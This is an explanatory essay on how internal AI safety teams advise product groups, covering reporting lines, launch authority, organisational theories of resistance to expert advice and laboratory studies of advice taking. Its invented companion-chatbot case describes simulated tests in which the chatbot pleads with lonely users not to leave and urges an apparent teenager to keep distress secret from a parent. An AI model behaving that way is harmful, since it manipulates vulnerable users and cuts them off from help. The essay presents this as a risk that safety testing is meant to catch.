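# How internal AI safety teams advise product groups: role design, influence and resistance

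## What internal safety teams do and how their role can be designed

An internal AI safety team is a group of specialists who look for ways their company's AI products could harm people and try to persuade the builders to change those products. In a large company, one central safety team usually serves many product groups. A product group consists of the managers, engineers and designers who build and launch a product, and the company judges them on that product's success. The safety team is separate from these groups and does not manage the people whose work it wants to change. Many companies call this work responsible AI (RAI), which covers the fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability of AI products.

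Long before AI, writers on organisations distinguished line managers, who run the core work and are responsible for its results, from staff specialists, who advise line managers but have no authority over them. Safety teams are staff specialists. They know about the risks, but the product group controls the product, the schedule and often the decision to launch.

An internal safety team starts by assessing risk: whom a feature could hurt, how badly and how likely that is. It then tests whether the feared behaviour occurs, including through red teaming, in which testers attack a system as a hostile user might. The team also interprets policy, since engineers cannot tell from a company rule against emotional manipulation whether a chatbot may say that it missed the user. It gives design advice, ideally suggesting a change that removes the risk and keeps what the product group wanted. Finally,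 it conducts a launch review, checking a product or model for risks before release. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives examples of most of these tasks, including a central red team that ran more than 100 operations in 2025 and experts who help engineers apply the company's internal standard.

Product groups have reason to welcome much of this help, such as when a tester finds an embarrassing flaw before customers do. Problems start when removing a risk takes time or money, or drives users away. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. Those inside product teams often had to express their safety work in clicks, new users or churn (the rate at which customers leave), and most interviewees found its real effect hard to measure. The interviews are old and the researchers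 recruited through personal contacts, but later work reports similar pressures. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) describes product managers who face high uncertainty, diffused responsibility and a lack of incentives. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies and found that safety staff often work to deadlines and budgets that product teams set.

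A product manager who resists advice may still care about safety. Everyone can see the drawbacks of a delay this quarter, while the benefit is that a harm doesn't happen, possibly to someone the manager would never have heard of.

### The design choices

A company that sets up a safety team has to settle at least seven things, and where nobody decides them on purpose, habit will.

A product group can approach the safety team, the safety team can approach the product group, or a rule can require contact. If contact is voluntary, the groups that come forward will tend to be those already worried about their product, although the others need advice more. A rule addresses this by setting conditions under which a group must consult the safety team. At Microsoft, one such condition is a foreseeable risk of significant physical or psychological injury. For generative AI, employees there answer a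 few factual questions and are automatically directed to the relevant requirements. But someone in the product group still has to describe the feature, and a description that makes it sound routine may not trigger any requirements.

How hard advice is to follow depends largely on when the safety team gives it. When a product is only a concept, dropping it wastes no more than a few meetings, but there is nothing to test, so the adviser can speak only in generalities. Shortly before launch, the adviser can point to an actual failure, but every repair is expensive. *Making the Right Thing* (2025), a study of how companies choose among AI concepts, gives some reason to start early. Practitioners who assessed several concepts side by side rejected some of them primarily on ethical grounds. It also notes that some firms already have central governance teams that decide which concepts to pursue.

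Safety teams can also have different levels of authority over a launch. The product group may ignore an adviser. It must hear a reviewer but can still decide otherwise. An approver must agree before the launch can happen. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control and accountability in frontier AI, similarly distinguishes between recommending a stop, requesting a delay and actually stopping. It compares the power to stop with a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the rocket and the station does not have to win an argument first. The paper also raises the question of who, by name, is accountable for the decision when a company deploys a system despite a serious warning.

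Job titles are a poor guide to how much authority a role has. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' published safety rules, could not determine whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer owned the company's AI risks or only advised on them. An approver's power also depends on who can overrule them. Rakova and colleagues ran a workshop where several groups wanted a veto that no other consideration could override, available at many levels, from individual employees to board members. The participants were self-selected and interested in responsible AI, so product managers might have wanted something different.

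Companies must also decide where safety specialists work. An embedded adviser is a safety specialist who works inside one product group, whoever they formally report to. A champion is a member of the product group who promotes safety work there alongside an ordinary job. Champions know the product and have their colleagues' trust, but they also have deadlines to meet in that job. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) contrasts champions with non-champions, who encounter responsible-AI concerns in their everyday work but aren't motivated to lead on them. In a hub-and-spoke design, a central team sets rules and supplies expertise, while champions or embedded advisers apply them in the product groups. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* reports that eleven of twelve panellists favoured a similar mix of central and decentralised management. These are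 opinions, several of them from people who run such programmes. The article also warns that a central team with a broad remit can become a bottleneck, and that one without clear decision rights has responsibility without authority.

Where an adviser works and whom the adviser reports to are separate choices. An embedded adviser who reports to the product manager may need to contradict the person who decides their pay and promotion. An adviser who reports to the central team is freer to object but may be easier to leave out of the meetings where the product group makes its decisions. The same question comes up at the top of a company. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role. Such a merger could bring safety staff closer to decisions or weaken their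 independence from the people who make them, and one cannot tell which from the organisation chart alone.

Who pays for safety advice gets less attention than it should. If the company funds the safety team centrally, product groups spend only time on reviews, and the team will probably ration them by making groups wait. If product groups pay for each review or for an embedded safety adviser, they can buy less advice when money is short, which may well be when they are also cutting corners elsewhere.

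Escalation means taking a disagreement between advisers and a product group to a more senior decision-maker. The company has to say who may do this, to whom, how quickly an answer must come, and what happens to the launch in the meantime. If the launch goes ahead before the executives decide, the safety team loses when the decision is slow, but if the launch waits, the delay puts pressure on the product group. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a proposal for a single project to build artificial general intelligence, would let any staff member concerned about an imminent and extreme risk trigger an initial halt, and would require increasingly senior approval for longer ones. Nobody has shown that this works in a company with products to ship. Among the twelve published frameworks, ten scored at least half marks for their protocols for deciding whether to proceed, but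 only Microsoft's explicitly designated risk owners.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot group is two weeks from launching a companion feature. The companion has a constant personality, remembers what the user has confided and opens a conversation every evening. The group's target for the quarter is daily use. The safety team, which learned of the feature late, runs 200 simulated conversations with test users who seem lonely, grieving or underage. In 31 of them the companion pleads with the user not to leave, and in a few it discourages an apparent teenager from telling a parent about feeling desperate. The concern behind the test is familiar. Microsoft lists emotional dependency among the risks of conversational AI and says these risks are greater for vulnerable users, including children.

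The safety team wants to remove the companion's pleading, give users in distress a route to human help, and keep minors off the feature until age checks work. It estimates that this will take five weeks. The product manager raises three objections, each with some merit: early testers loved the companion's warmth, 200 staged conversations are weak evidence about real users, and the company has already bought the advertising.

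If the safety team is an adviser, it can send its findings, show the transcripts and offer to write the model's new instructions. The manager can accept the easy part, a revised goodbye that takes two days' work, and leave out the age checks without having to explain why. There is little open conflict. The adviser has a motive to soften the wording because it hopes to be invited next time, and the manager can later say truthfully that the group consulted the safety team.

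When the safety team acts as a reviewer, a launch cannot proceed until the executive who decides on it has read the team's findings and the manager's written answer. The executive can still choose to launch, but the disagreement is now on record with names attached. An executive who reads that the companion urged a simulated fourteen-year-old to keep a secret may hesitate where the manager did not. The two sides are likely to fight over the document's wording, such as whether the risk is "high" or "medium". If the product group hands in its file two days before launch, the executive may read the findings, but no one will have time to act on them.

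A safety lead whose approval is required can withhold it and let the launch date pass. More probably, the lead and the manager bargain, and the companion is released only to adults, without the evening messages, and to one user in twenty for the first month. Because the manager needs the lead's approval, they have a reason to bring better evidence. If the two can't agree, the manager escalates to someone who can overrule the lead. The conflict is visible because the lead is now responsible for a three-week delay and the advertising costs that come with it. Other groups may call their next companion a "personalised assistant" to avoid triggering the approval requirement. Approving the feature is also a risk for the lead, who will share responsibility if it later harms someone.

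Two weeks is too little time for the full repair, however much authority the team has. Four months earlier, an adviser with no formal power could have suggested a companion that lets people leave, and the change might have taken one meeting. Authority and early involvement can partly substitute for each other, so it is risky to judge a safety team by its formal powers alone.

### What would count as influence

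Suppose the companion launches three weeks late, without the pleading. Influence could mean that the product group consulted the safety team, changed a design, delayed a launch or stopped one, so whether the team had influence here depends on the definition.

Consultation is the easiest part of a safety team's work to count. Microsoft reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 450 reviews of what it calls sensitive uses. These figures show extensive contact with product groups but cannot show its effect, since a group can go through a review without changing anything.

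It is hard to credit a design change to the safety team's advice because nobody builds the version the product group would have shipped without it. The chatbot group might have dropped the pleading anyway after its own testers complained. Or an argument with the safety team the year before might have led the group to leave the pleading out from the start, in which case the advice worked but no document records it.

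Delays are poor evidence of a safety team's influence because they have many causes, and people may blame the one that suits them. Engineers who are behind schedule may blame the safety review, while a manager who does not want to look careless may blame the engineers. Even stopped launches, which should be the clearest sign of influence, are hard to use as evidence, because companies have little reason to publicize products they abandoned and an idea dropped early may also have had a weak business case. The number of refusals doesn't measure an approver's power either. An approver who never refuses could be approving everything without scrutiny, or could be so predictable that product groups fix the problems before they apply.

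### The kinds of evidence

Little of this work leaves a public trace, so researchers have mostly studied it by asking people about it. Deng and eight co-authors (five of the nine work at Microsoft Research) looked for peer-reviewed empirical studies of responsible-AI practice in industry, ending their search in August 2025. They found 161, of which 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. Surveys were used in 28, workshops in 26, contextual inquiry (watching people at work and questioning them as they go) in three, and controlled experiments in two. These counts overlap because 18 of the workshop papers also used interviews.

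Interviews are good at showing how people understood a disagreement and why they resented it, but much weaker at showing whether the advice changed the product. The adviser and the manager may remember the same launch differently, and researchers who interview only one of them can't detect the discrepancy. According to Deng and colleagues, research has concentrated on machine-learning engineers, responsible-AI specialists and researchers who study users, and should widen to roles such as product managers, legal staff and executives. This is a serious gap in research on why product groups take or refuse advice, because the people who make those decisions are underrepresented. Surveys reach more people, but they also rely on self-reports.

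Only two of the studies are controlled experiments, so the collection offers almost no basis for causal claims. A company that gives its safety team a veto may also have more cautious leaders or lawyers, or a riskier product, and any of these could explain what it launches. Isolating the effect of the veto would require comparable product groups that differ only in whether the safety team advises them or approves their launches. Few studies observe teams for long, so there is also little evidence on whether a role that works in its first year still works after a change of executive or a bad quarter.

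The age of the studies also matters, because most concern predictive machine learning and the reviewers are unsure how far the findings apply to generative AI. They suggest that future research look at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Only nine of the papers included participants from Asia.

Other kinds of evidence address parts of this topic. Organisational theory offers explanations for resistance, most of which predate AI companies. Laboratory experiments can isolate what makes a person take advice, though usually among strangers with little at stake. Field studies of safety and risk advisers in other industries cover real careers and accidents, but those industries have different laws and often move more slowly. Company documents record the rules a company is willing to publish, which can differ greatly from what it does in practice. Trials of particular ways to engage product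 teams come closest to testing an arrangement, though they are typically short and limited to one setting. Case reports show what happened in a single dispute, but they mostly cover disputes that became news, and arguments over details such as a chatbot's goodbye message are seldom reported.

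## Organisational theories of why expert advice meets resistance

Managers clashed with in-house experts long before companies had AI safety teams. Different theories attribute this conflict to the adviser's career, the way the adviser tries to help, rivalry between professions, the company's need to look responsible, or the adviser's distance from the work. Most of these theories rest on argument or on one person's observations, so it is safer to treat them as mechanisms to look for than as established findings. Identifying the cause matters because a remedy for one can make another worse.

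### Advisers who must prove their worth

In 1950 the sociologist Melville Dalton published a study of conflict between staff and line managers in industrial plants. In such disputes, staff specialists typically complain that line managers avoid and ignore them, while line managers complain that the specialists do not understand the real work and get in its way. Dalton blamed the staff managers' conspicuous ambition, their anxiety to justify their existence, and their dependence on the line managers they advised.

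The specialist's anxiety about justifying a salary explains most about why advice meets resistance. A line manager can point to what the plant produced. A staff specialist can point only to changes that other people adopted, and so has to keep proposing changes. Every proposal implies that the present method is poor and that the manager in charge failed to notice. If the manager accepts the change and it works, the specialist takes some of the credit, but if it fails, the manager still answers for the lost output. The manager can therefore have good reason to refuse a proposal even when it would benefit the company.

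Acquisition Talk's *Staffs set up a hierarchy within a hierarchy* (2019), a blog post on the same conflict, describes a dilemma for the specialists. If line managers never accept their recommendations, they cannot justify their jobs. When an executive does accept one, the executive is using formal authority to apply the staff's judgement, and managers further down can usually tell.

*Men Who Manage* (Dalton, 2017; first published in 1959) drew chiefly on three factories and a department store in the central United States, with workforces from about 400 to about 20,000. Dalton had first-hand experience of two of the firms, and his employment, fieldwork and return visits stretched over more than a decade. He found that middle and lower line managers evaded staff rules, while relations near the top were fairly harmonious. At a factory of about 8,000 people that he called Milo, staff officers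 also had the unofficial job of helping senior line executives learn of irregularities in production, so a foreman who knew this had good reason to show a visiting expert as little as possible.

In the chatbot example, the safety team's finding that the companion pleads with users also reflects on the people who wrote its personality. If Dalton was right, they will resist less if one of their own testers reports the pleading, and more if the safety team shows its transcripts to executives first. Responses should also differ by rank, with senior executives speaking warmly of safety in general while the chatbot group describes its feature to the safety team as vaguely as it can.

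Not all of this carries over to AI companies. Dalton's staff and line managers differed in age, education and social standing, which caused some of the friction, whereas an AI engineer and a safety researcher may have the same degree from the same department. The career problem carries over better and may even be worse, since a safety team's successes are harms that did not happen. How common the conflict was in Dalton's own day is also unclear. In one study of line and staff relations at twelve companies, the two sides seemed to know exactly what to expect of each other at only one. But in a 1969 study, Belasco and Alutto indicated that the conflict might be milder than earlier writers had assumed, and different in nature.

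Management textbooks recommend stating the staff role clearly, playing down any control it involves, and having the specialists try to win line managers' trust. For a safety team, this might mean letting the chatbot group announce the new goodbye message as its own idea. But a team that gives away the credit for every change has little to show when executives next decide its budget.

### Who gets to diagnose the problem

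Edgar Schein, an MIT psychologist who advised companies for decades, thought that advisers often cause resistance by the way they help. In *A General Philosophy of Helping*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he describes a failure of his own from 1965. The top managers of a young technology company had asked him to make them more effective as a team, so he began sitting in on their weekly meetings. When he pointed out that they interrupted, shouted at and blamed one another, they thanked him, said they were rather ashamed, and carried on exactly as before for months.

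Schein eventually realised that the managers were shouting to test ideas, because they had to choose technologies and products in an industry where nobody knew what would work. The company was also growing fast, which contradicted his belief that such a group must be failing. He stopped correcting the managers' manners and started writing the ideas that were getting lost in the noise on a flipchart. They told him that he was now really helping.

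He explains this with three models of consultation, which differ in who works out what is wrong. In the purchase of expertise, the client does this alone and asks the consultant only for a piece of information. This is quick, but it fails whenever the client has asked the wrong question. For example, the chatbot manager might ask the safety team for a list of phrases that the companion should never use when a conversation ends. The team supplies the list and the group blocks the phrases, but the companion learns to act sulky instead.

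In the doctor-and-patient model, the consultant examines the client, makes the diagnosis and prescribes a cure. This works only if the client points to the area that is actually sick, discloses what the consultant needs to know, believes the diagnosis, follows the prescription and stays well after the consultant leaves. Schein found that resentful clients denied their problems, grateful ones exaggerated them, and many filed the report without acting on it. The safety team in the example is acting as doctor to a manager who did not ask for a diagnosis. He rejects the diagnosis when he replies that 200 staged conversations are weak evidence, and he rejects the prescription when he points to the advertising the company has bought.

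In process consultation, the model Schein preferred, the client and consultant work out the problem together. The consultant begins with questions and, when new ideas are needed, offers several possibilities rather than one recommendation. Schein's reason was that once a consultant takes over a problem, the client can wait for an answer and then distance themselves from it. A safety adviser using this model with a group building a companion chatbot would ask the group how the chatbot should respond when a user says goodbye, and would have the group's writers play a lonely user. If Schein was right, the group would still defend the resulting change a year later if a new manager asked why the chatbot lets users leave so easily.

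Schein's model was meant for invited consultants, and it is doubtful how well it suits an internal safety team. He assumed that clients seek help and mean well, and he advised consultants to turn down clients whose goals they could not accept. A safety team cannot turn down a product group, and the groups with the worst goals may need its advice most. Asking questions also takes time, and Schein admitted that clients may see it as stalling, which would be a reasonable complaint from a product manager two weeks before launch.

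Schein did write that consultants should not withhold their expertise when a client is about to make an error. He also said they must consider people affected by the work whom they may never meet, which in this case would include the lonely and underage users. Other practitioners thought he still favoured process consultation too heavily. *Consulting Approaches Two Basic Styles*, written by practising managers, argues that the doctor's approach and the process consultant's suit different situations. Both sides relied largely on professional experience. Schein's evidence comes from his own clients, with no comparison group.

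Peter Block, another writer on consulting, sorted the consultant's roles by who controls the work. In the expert role, the manager hands over the problem and the consultant decides what to do, much as Schein's doctor does. In the collaborative role, they share the diagnosis, the plan and the responsibility, which is close to process consultation. In the pair-of-hands role, the manager has already decided what to do and the consultant only carries it out.

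An adviser who acts as a pair of hands can easily appear successful. Suppose the chatbot manager asks the safety team only to rewrite the goodbye message. The team is welcome and busy, and the manager may praise it for being practical, but it meets no resistance because it no longer says anything the manager might resist. An expert who prescribes the full five-week repair will probably meet open refusal, but at least everyone will know that a disagreement exists. A collaborative adviser has a better chance than either of changing the feature, but this approach takes a good deal of the product group's time, and the adviser may find it awkward to object later to a plan that the two sides wrote together.

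The sociologist Andrew Abbott's work on professions suggests why two reasonable people often cannot settle who owns a problem, although Schein and Block both treat this as something they can do. Occupations compete for control over tasks, which Abbott called jurisdiction, and a group strengthens its claim to a task by getting others to accept its definition of the problem. A safety specialist sees the companion's pleading as manipulation. A designer may see it as part of a character, a lawyer as a possible consumer-protection case, and a data analyst as the reason users came back. Under each description, a different person seems best placed to deal with it.

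On this theory, the subject of the advice matters as much as its quality. The chatbot's designers may readily accept that it must never explain how to make a poison, since they never saw poisons as their responsibility, but argue at length about its tone of voice, which they see as theirs to decide. The strongest resistance might come from people whose skills most resemble the safety team's, such as user researchers who have studied distressed customers for years and see no need for a second opinion.

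Another, simpler source of resistance is competition for resources. *Professional Pluralism in an Industrial Organization* describes large technology-based companies as having many "managements", each pursuing the goals of its own specialty, which clash because they draw on the same limited resources. Somebody else has already planned to use the five weeks of engineering time that the safety team wants.

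The two teams could divide responsibility, with the designers deciding the companion's voice and the safety team deciding what it does when a user is in distress or under age. This would end a lot of arguments, but under a strict division each team could reasonably leave a slowly growing emotional dependency to the other, because it involves both the voice and the distress.

### Reviews that exist for outsiders

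Meyer and Rowan's (1977) theory in *Institutionalized Organizations* implies that a product group can ignore advice without resisting it. *Institutionalized Organizations* argues that outsiders' expectations of a proper organisation work as myths. An organisation that builds these myths into its formal structure gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structure helps with the work. Because the structure and the work can interfere with each other, the organisation allows them to diverge, which is called decoupling. Close inspection would expose the gap, so the organisation relies on what Meyer and Rowan called "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection and evaluation.

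Suppose the chatbot company has a launch review because business customers and regulators ask whether it has one. The chatbot group fills in the form truthfully, writing under "minors" that age checks are planned. The reviewer records this as a mitigation, and nobody tests whether a twelve-year-old can get into the finished app. Both the group and the reviewer may sincerely believe in the process.

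If this is what happens, the number of rules should rise with outside attention rather than with danger, and there should be plenty of paperwork, few arguments and hardly any testing of what users receive. Companies have a strong incentive to carry on this way. Talking About Organizations' *Institutionalized Rules and Formal Structures* lists, among the ideas Meyer and Rowan proposed for research, that organisations that adopt more of these rules are often more successful and better able to survive. If an executive asks whether the review process is working, staff may therefore honestly answer that it is, because customers are satisfied. Interviews with staff at AI companies would be needed to find out whether the companies work like this.

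A gap between written rules and actual practice can be useful. A rule written for every product fits none of them exactly, and loose enforcement lets a competent group achieve the rule's purpose without following it literally. For example, a requirement to route distressed users to a human makes sense for a companion app but very little for a tool that sorts invoices. However, the company would need to know which of its groups are competent, and it can hardly find out without inspecting their work.

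The remedy is to inspect the product as well as the file, preferably using people who did not help write the file. This contradicts the advice that follows from Dalton, because reporting upwards on what a group actually shipped is the unofficial job that made Milo's experts unwelcome. It is also hard to reconcile with process consultation. Schein asked advisers to assume constructive intent, and in Meyer and Rowan's theory a general assumption of good faith keeps people from noticing the gap.

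### How close the adviser should stand

Banks and many other companies use the three lines of defence model to try to separate helping from inspecting. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI company might use it. The first line is the managers who build products and manage the risks of those products. The second line is specialists who help those managers and also monitor and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which checks everyone else's work and reports to the board of directors instead of to management.

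A central safety team does the work of the second line, since it both helps and challenges. Schuett would mostly have given this job to risk, legal and compliance staff. He thought AI companies should arguably avoid assigning it to their technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which rarely regarded risk management as their responsibility. For big technology companies, he suggested widening the duties of the existing risk team, because a new one for AI could blur who was responsible. He was describing companies in December 2022, when most of the smaller AI laboratories had no dedicated risk team. In Abbott's terms, this is a claim about which profession has jurisdiction over the work, and some safety researchers would surely contest it.

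Whoever does the job has to be close enough to the chatbot group to help it and far enough away to challenge it.

The case for keeping advisers close to product groups is mainly that they get better information. Schuett reports the criticism that, under the three lines model, risk specialists may not realise they see only what the product side chooses to show them. A distant adviser to the chatbot group gets a two-page description of a friendly assistant with a memory, while one who sits in the weekly design meeting hears somebody suggest that the companion should sound a little hurt when users leave, and can object on the spot. People also tell a colleague about half-formed worries that they would never put on a form. Late in his career, Schein (2016) pressed this point harder in *Humble Consulting*, arguing that consultants should abandon professional distance and work with clients more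 personally, because the problems have become too messy for a quick diagnosis. Even an independent adviser's judgement is not worth much if it rests on the wrong facts or arrives after the decision. Internal auditors, who are the most distant of all, have a reputation in other industries for stepping in too late.

The main argument for keeping advisers at a distance from product groups is that close advisers risk capture, meaning that they come to see things as the group does. This can happen without bad faith. After four months of weekly meetings, an adviser may have helped to name the product and argued for the compromise that the group is about to ship. In finance, critics have complained that risk specialists sit too close to the people who make the profits and pick up their appetite for risk. An outside opinion is most useful when the whole product group is mistaken, but a close adviser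 is more likely than a distant one to share the mistake. Capture is also harder to detect than late advice. Everyone notices when advice is late, and somebody can change the schedule, but a captured adviser who raises no concerns looks the same as an adviser who has found no problems.

Because it is hard to tell when a product group has captured its safety advisers, there is a stronger case for keeping them at a distance when a harm would be grave and hard to undo. Working closely with the group makes more sense when the company can fix a fault after launch. The companion presents both kinds of problem, because the group can change its goodbye message within days but cannot undo what happened to a teenager who kept a secret on the companion's advice.

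The three lines model deals with the conflict by giving the two jobs to different people. Risk specialists can work near the product because auditors, who do not, will check on them. This helps the board, whose outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives tell them, so they need someone inside the company who does not answer to those executives. It helps less with a particular launch, because an audit may find that the company's reviews miss emotional dependency only after people have been talking to the companion for months. A company could make a similar split inside the safety team, with one specialist helping to design the feature and a colleague who has never worked on it reviewing the result. The colleague would have to learn the product from scratch, which takes time that a small laboratory may not have.

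Extra layers of oversight can make people less careful. The product manager may relax because the safety team will catch any problem, and the safety team may relax because of the auditors. Distance on an organisation chart also does not guarantee independence. Schuett notes that people in other industries often see internal auditors as siding with management. He attributes this to how companies set up the audit function and whom they hire, which is plausible but could be used to excuse almost any failure of the model.

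There is little evidence that the model reduces risk, despite its wide use. It spread rapidly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and in a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75 per cent said that their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of its effect on risk. The closest was a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. That survey covered only auditing and measured only perceived risk. Schuett thought randomised trials of such arrangements were not feasible, although a company with dozens of product groups could at least vary which of them get an embedded adviser.

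### Telling the causes apart

Several of these mechanisms are hard to tell apart from outside. A launch review without arguments could mean that the safety team has persuaded everyone, that it now just does what the product group asks, that the product group has won over its adviser, or that nobody reads the files. Testing the released product would distinguish the first explanation from the others. Open conflict can also have several causes. The chatbot manager may resent the adviser's manner, the threat to his standing or losing five weeks, and he may not know which.

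| Mechanism | Visible sign | Remedy | Where the remedy conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists must propose changes to justify their jobs, which threatens line managers (Dalton) | Executives praise the safety team while product groups evade it | Play down control and let the product group take the credit | The team cannot show its worth at budget time, and inspection becomes harder |
| The adviser takes over the diagnosis, so the client does not own the answer (Schein) | Product groups file reports and return to old habits | Diagnose the problem together | Takes time, and assumes the good faith that an inspector has to question |
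| The manager keeps control and uses the adviser as a pair of hands (Block) | Friendly relations and many small requests | Share the diagnosis and the plan | The adviser may become too attached to the plan to criticise it |
| Professions compete to define and control a task (Abbott) | Disputes over whose problem it is, fiercest between similar specialists | Agree who decides what | Strict borders leave gaps and discourage joint diagnosis |
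| The review satisfies outsiders and has little connection with the work (Meyer and Rowan) | Complete files, few arguments, little testing of released products | Inspect what users receive | Makes the adviser look like an informer |
| A close adviser adopts the product group's view (Schuett) | Concerns become rarer the longer the adviser stays | Add a reviewer who did not work on the product | The reviewer knows less and arrives later |
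| A distant adviser sees only what the group chooses to show (Schuett) | Late objections, based on an outdated description of the product | Bring the adviser into early design work | Raises the risk of capture |

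## Laboratory experiments on taking and refusing advice

Managers tend to have several reasons at once for turning down advice. Psychologists have tried to separate these reasons in the laboratory, where they can ask volunteers a question that doesn't affect their careers and change one feature of the advice at a time.

Most of these experiments follow a procedure that psychologists call the judge-adviser system, in which the "judge" is simply the person who has to decide. First the judge makes an estimate alone. Typical questions, according to *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (2025), concern the calories in food, the dates of historical events or the distances between cities. Next the experimenter shows the judge someone else's estimate. The judge then makes a final estimate and in some experiments earns money if it is accurate. The adviser usually has no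 chance to explain or argue. From the three numbers, researchers calculate how far the advice moved the judge:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a product manager first estimates that 2% of a chatbot's answers are harmful. The adviser estimates 10%, and the manager settles on 4.4%. The manager has moved 2.4 of the 8 percentage points between the two initial estimates, so the weight of advice is 2.4 / 8 = 0.3. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the manager adopted it completely.

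The formula is undefined when the adviser and the judge start with the same number, so researchers drop those cases. It also measures how far the judge moves toward the advice, not how accurate the final estimate is. If the true rate of harmful answers is 3%, a manager who ends at 4.4% has moved too far toward the advice.

An average weight can hide differences between individuals. Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, note that earlier researchers found people commonly ignore advice, split the difference or adopt the advice outright. An average of 0.3 could therefore come from ten managers who each move a little, or from three who accept the adviser's 10% and seven who don't move at all. In the second case, the safety team should find out how the seven differ from the three.

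### How far people move

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) explained people's use of advice in terms of egocentric discounting and reputation formation. Egocentric discounting is the tendency to give one's own opinion more weight than someone else's. In reputation formation, people decide over time how much an adviser is worth listening to.

Experiments have continued to find that people discount advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 346 results from 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. They also found signs of publication bias, which suggest that the true figure may be lower. The weight varied a lot between tasks. In one sample, professionals estimating the cost of holidays and furniture gave advice a weight of 0.40, while three samples of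 Dutch students forecasting coffee sales gave it between 0.51 and 0.68. Age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference, although hardly any of the samples consisted of children or people over 65.

People's beliefs about the adviser mattered most. People moved 48% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it was good, 37% when the description was neutral and 32% when the adviser sounded unreliable. Bailey and colleagues found a slight difference between the last two figures in their main statistical model but reported none in their discussion. They found no sign that people responded to how accurate the advice was, but they could judge accuracy for only 35% of the results.

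When the adviser was described neutrally, people moved 55% of the way toward the advice on subjective or uncertain questions and 35% on questions with a definite answer. This fits poorly with the prediction, drawn from Abbott's work on professions, that a chatbot's designers will argue longest about its tone of voice. But the volunteers had no professional territory to defend, and perhaps people are less open to advice on matters of taste when taste is their job.

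The usual benchmark for good use of advice is a weight of 0.5 on the adviser's estimate. If two people are equally well informed and make independent mistakes, averaging their estimates cancels some of the error. Suppose the true rate of harmful answers is 6%, and a manager estimates 2% while an adviser estimates 10%. Each is wrong by four points, but the midpoint is exactly right. Even if both estimates are too low, the midpoint's error is no larger than the average of their two errors.

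But an even split is not always right. *Context of advice* argues that even equal weight undervalues the advice when the adviser is an expert. A manager who was guessing should probably move almost all the way towards the view of a safety team that has run 200 test conversations. The manager may know more about whether users will abandon a less clingy companion. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends discounting advice on the grounds that laboratory volunteers bring habits from a world where trusting people too much can be very harmful. A product manager who has met advisers with their own agendas might reasonably have the same habit.

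Researchers disagree about why people discount advice, and the explanations imply different remedies. People may discount it because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. In that case, showing the manager the transcripts should work better than repeating the 10%. They may also stay too close to the first number they thought of, in which case the safety team would do better to speak before the manager has a number. If people simply think their own judgement is superior, neither remedy will help much.

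Sending more advisers may not help much. Yaniv (2012) reports that people give others' opinions about the same total weight whether they receive two, four or eight. If managers behave this way, a memo from eight safety specialists would have little more effect than a memo from two, even though eight independent opinions are better evidence.

### Advice that costs money

Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, tested whether charging for advice makes people take it more seriously. In the study, 73 students dated events in American history. They answered a set of 15 questions alone, then again with the option of seeing another student's estimates. The estimates were free for one set and cost $4 for another. Students earned 40 cents for each answer within ten years of the true date, so the fee equaled the earnings from ten such answers. Gino told them that the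 advice came from randomly chosen students, and the questions and advice were the same whether they paid or not.

The average weight was 0.72 for paid advice and 0.46 for free advice. Only 56% of the students bought the advice, so the buyers might have been people who already valued advice more. Gino therefore compared the buyers' use of paid advice with their own use of free advice and found about the same gap. In a second experiment, 88 participants received the advice whether they wanted it or not, and the weights were 0.62 when they had to pay and 0.42 when they did not. In a third experiment, according to the British Psychological Society (BPS), students used advice even more when it was more expensive.

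Gino attributes this to the sunk-cost fallacy, letting money already spent influence a decision it should no longer affect. People use advice they have paid for to avoid feeling that they wasted the money. Two earlier research teams also found that paying in advance increased the use of advice, but their advisers were experts, so participants might have taken the price as a sign of quality.

The first experiment supports making product groups pay for safety reviews less than it seems to. Almost everyone (95%) accepted the free advice. If students who declined advice are counted as giving it no weight, the average weight across the whole group was about 0.43 for free advice and about 0.40 for paid advice. The fee made buyers give the advice more weight, but it also led enough other students to decline the advice to cancel the gain.

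Paying for advice is also different from following it. The students could change a date for nothing, whereas the companion group would have to spend five weeks on repairs. Sunk costs could even work against the safety team, because the group has already paid for the advertising and built the feature, and may want to launch to avoid wasting that money.

The paid-advice result needs independent replication before a company relies on it. On the 2008 paper's page in the Many Co-Authors project, *Living #136*, authors can state where their data came from, why they did or did not retract the paper and whether they plan to replicate it. Gino has posted nothing there. The empty page doesn't help readers who want to check the data, but it is not evidence that anything is wrong with them. Gino is also one of the three researchers behind the larger of the two sets of findings on power.

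### Powerful people listen less

Product managers usually have more say over a launch than the people advising them. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) examined whether power makes people less willing to listen. The researchers began with real workplaces, asking 208 people who were about to start business school how much power they had in their jobs, including over pay and hiring. They then asked an average of four co-workers per person whether that person took colleagues' opinions into account.

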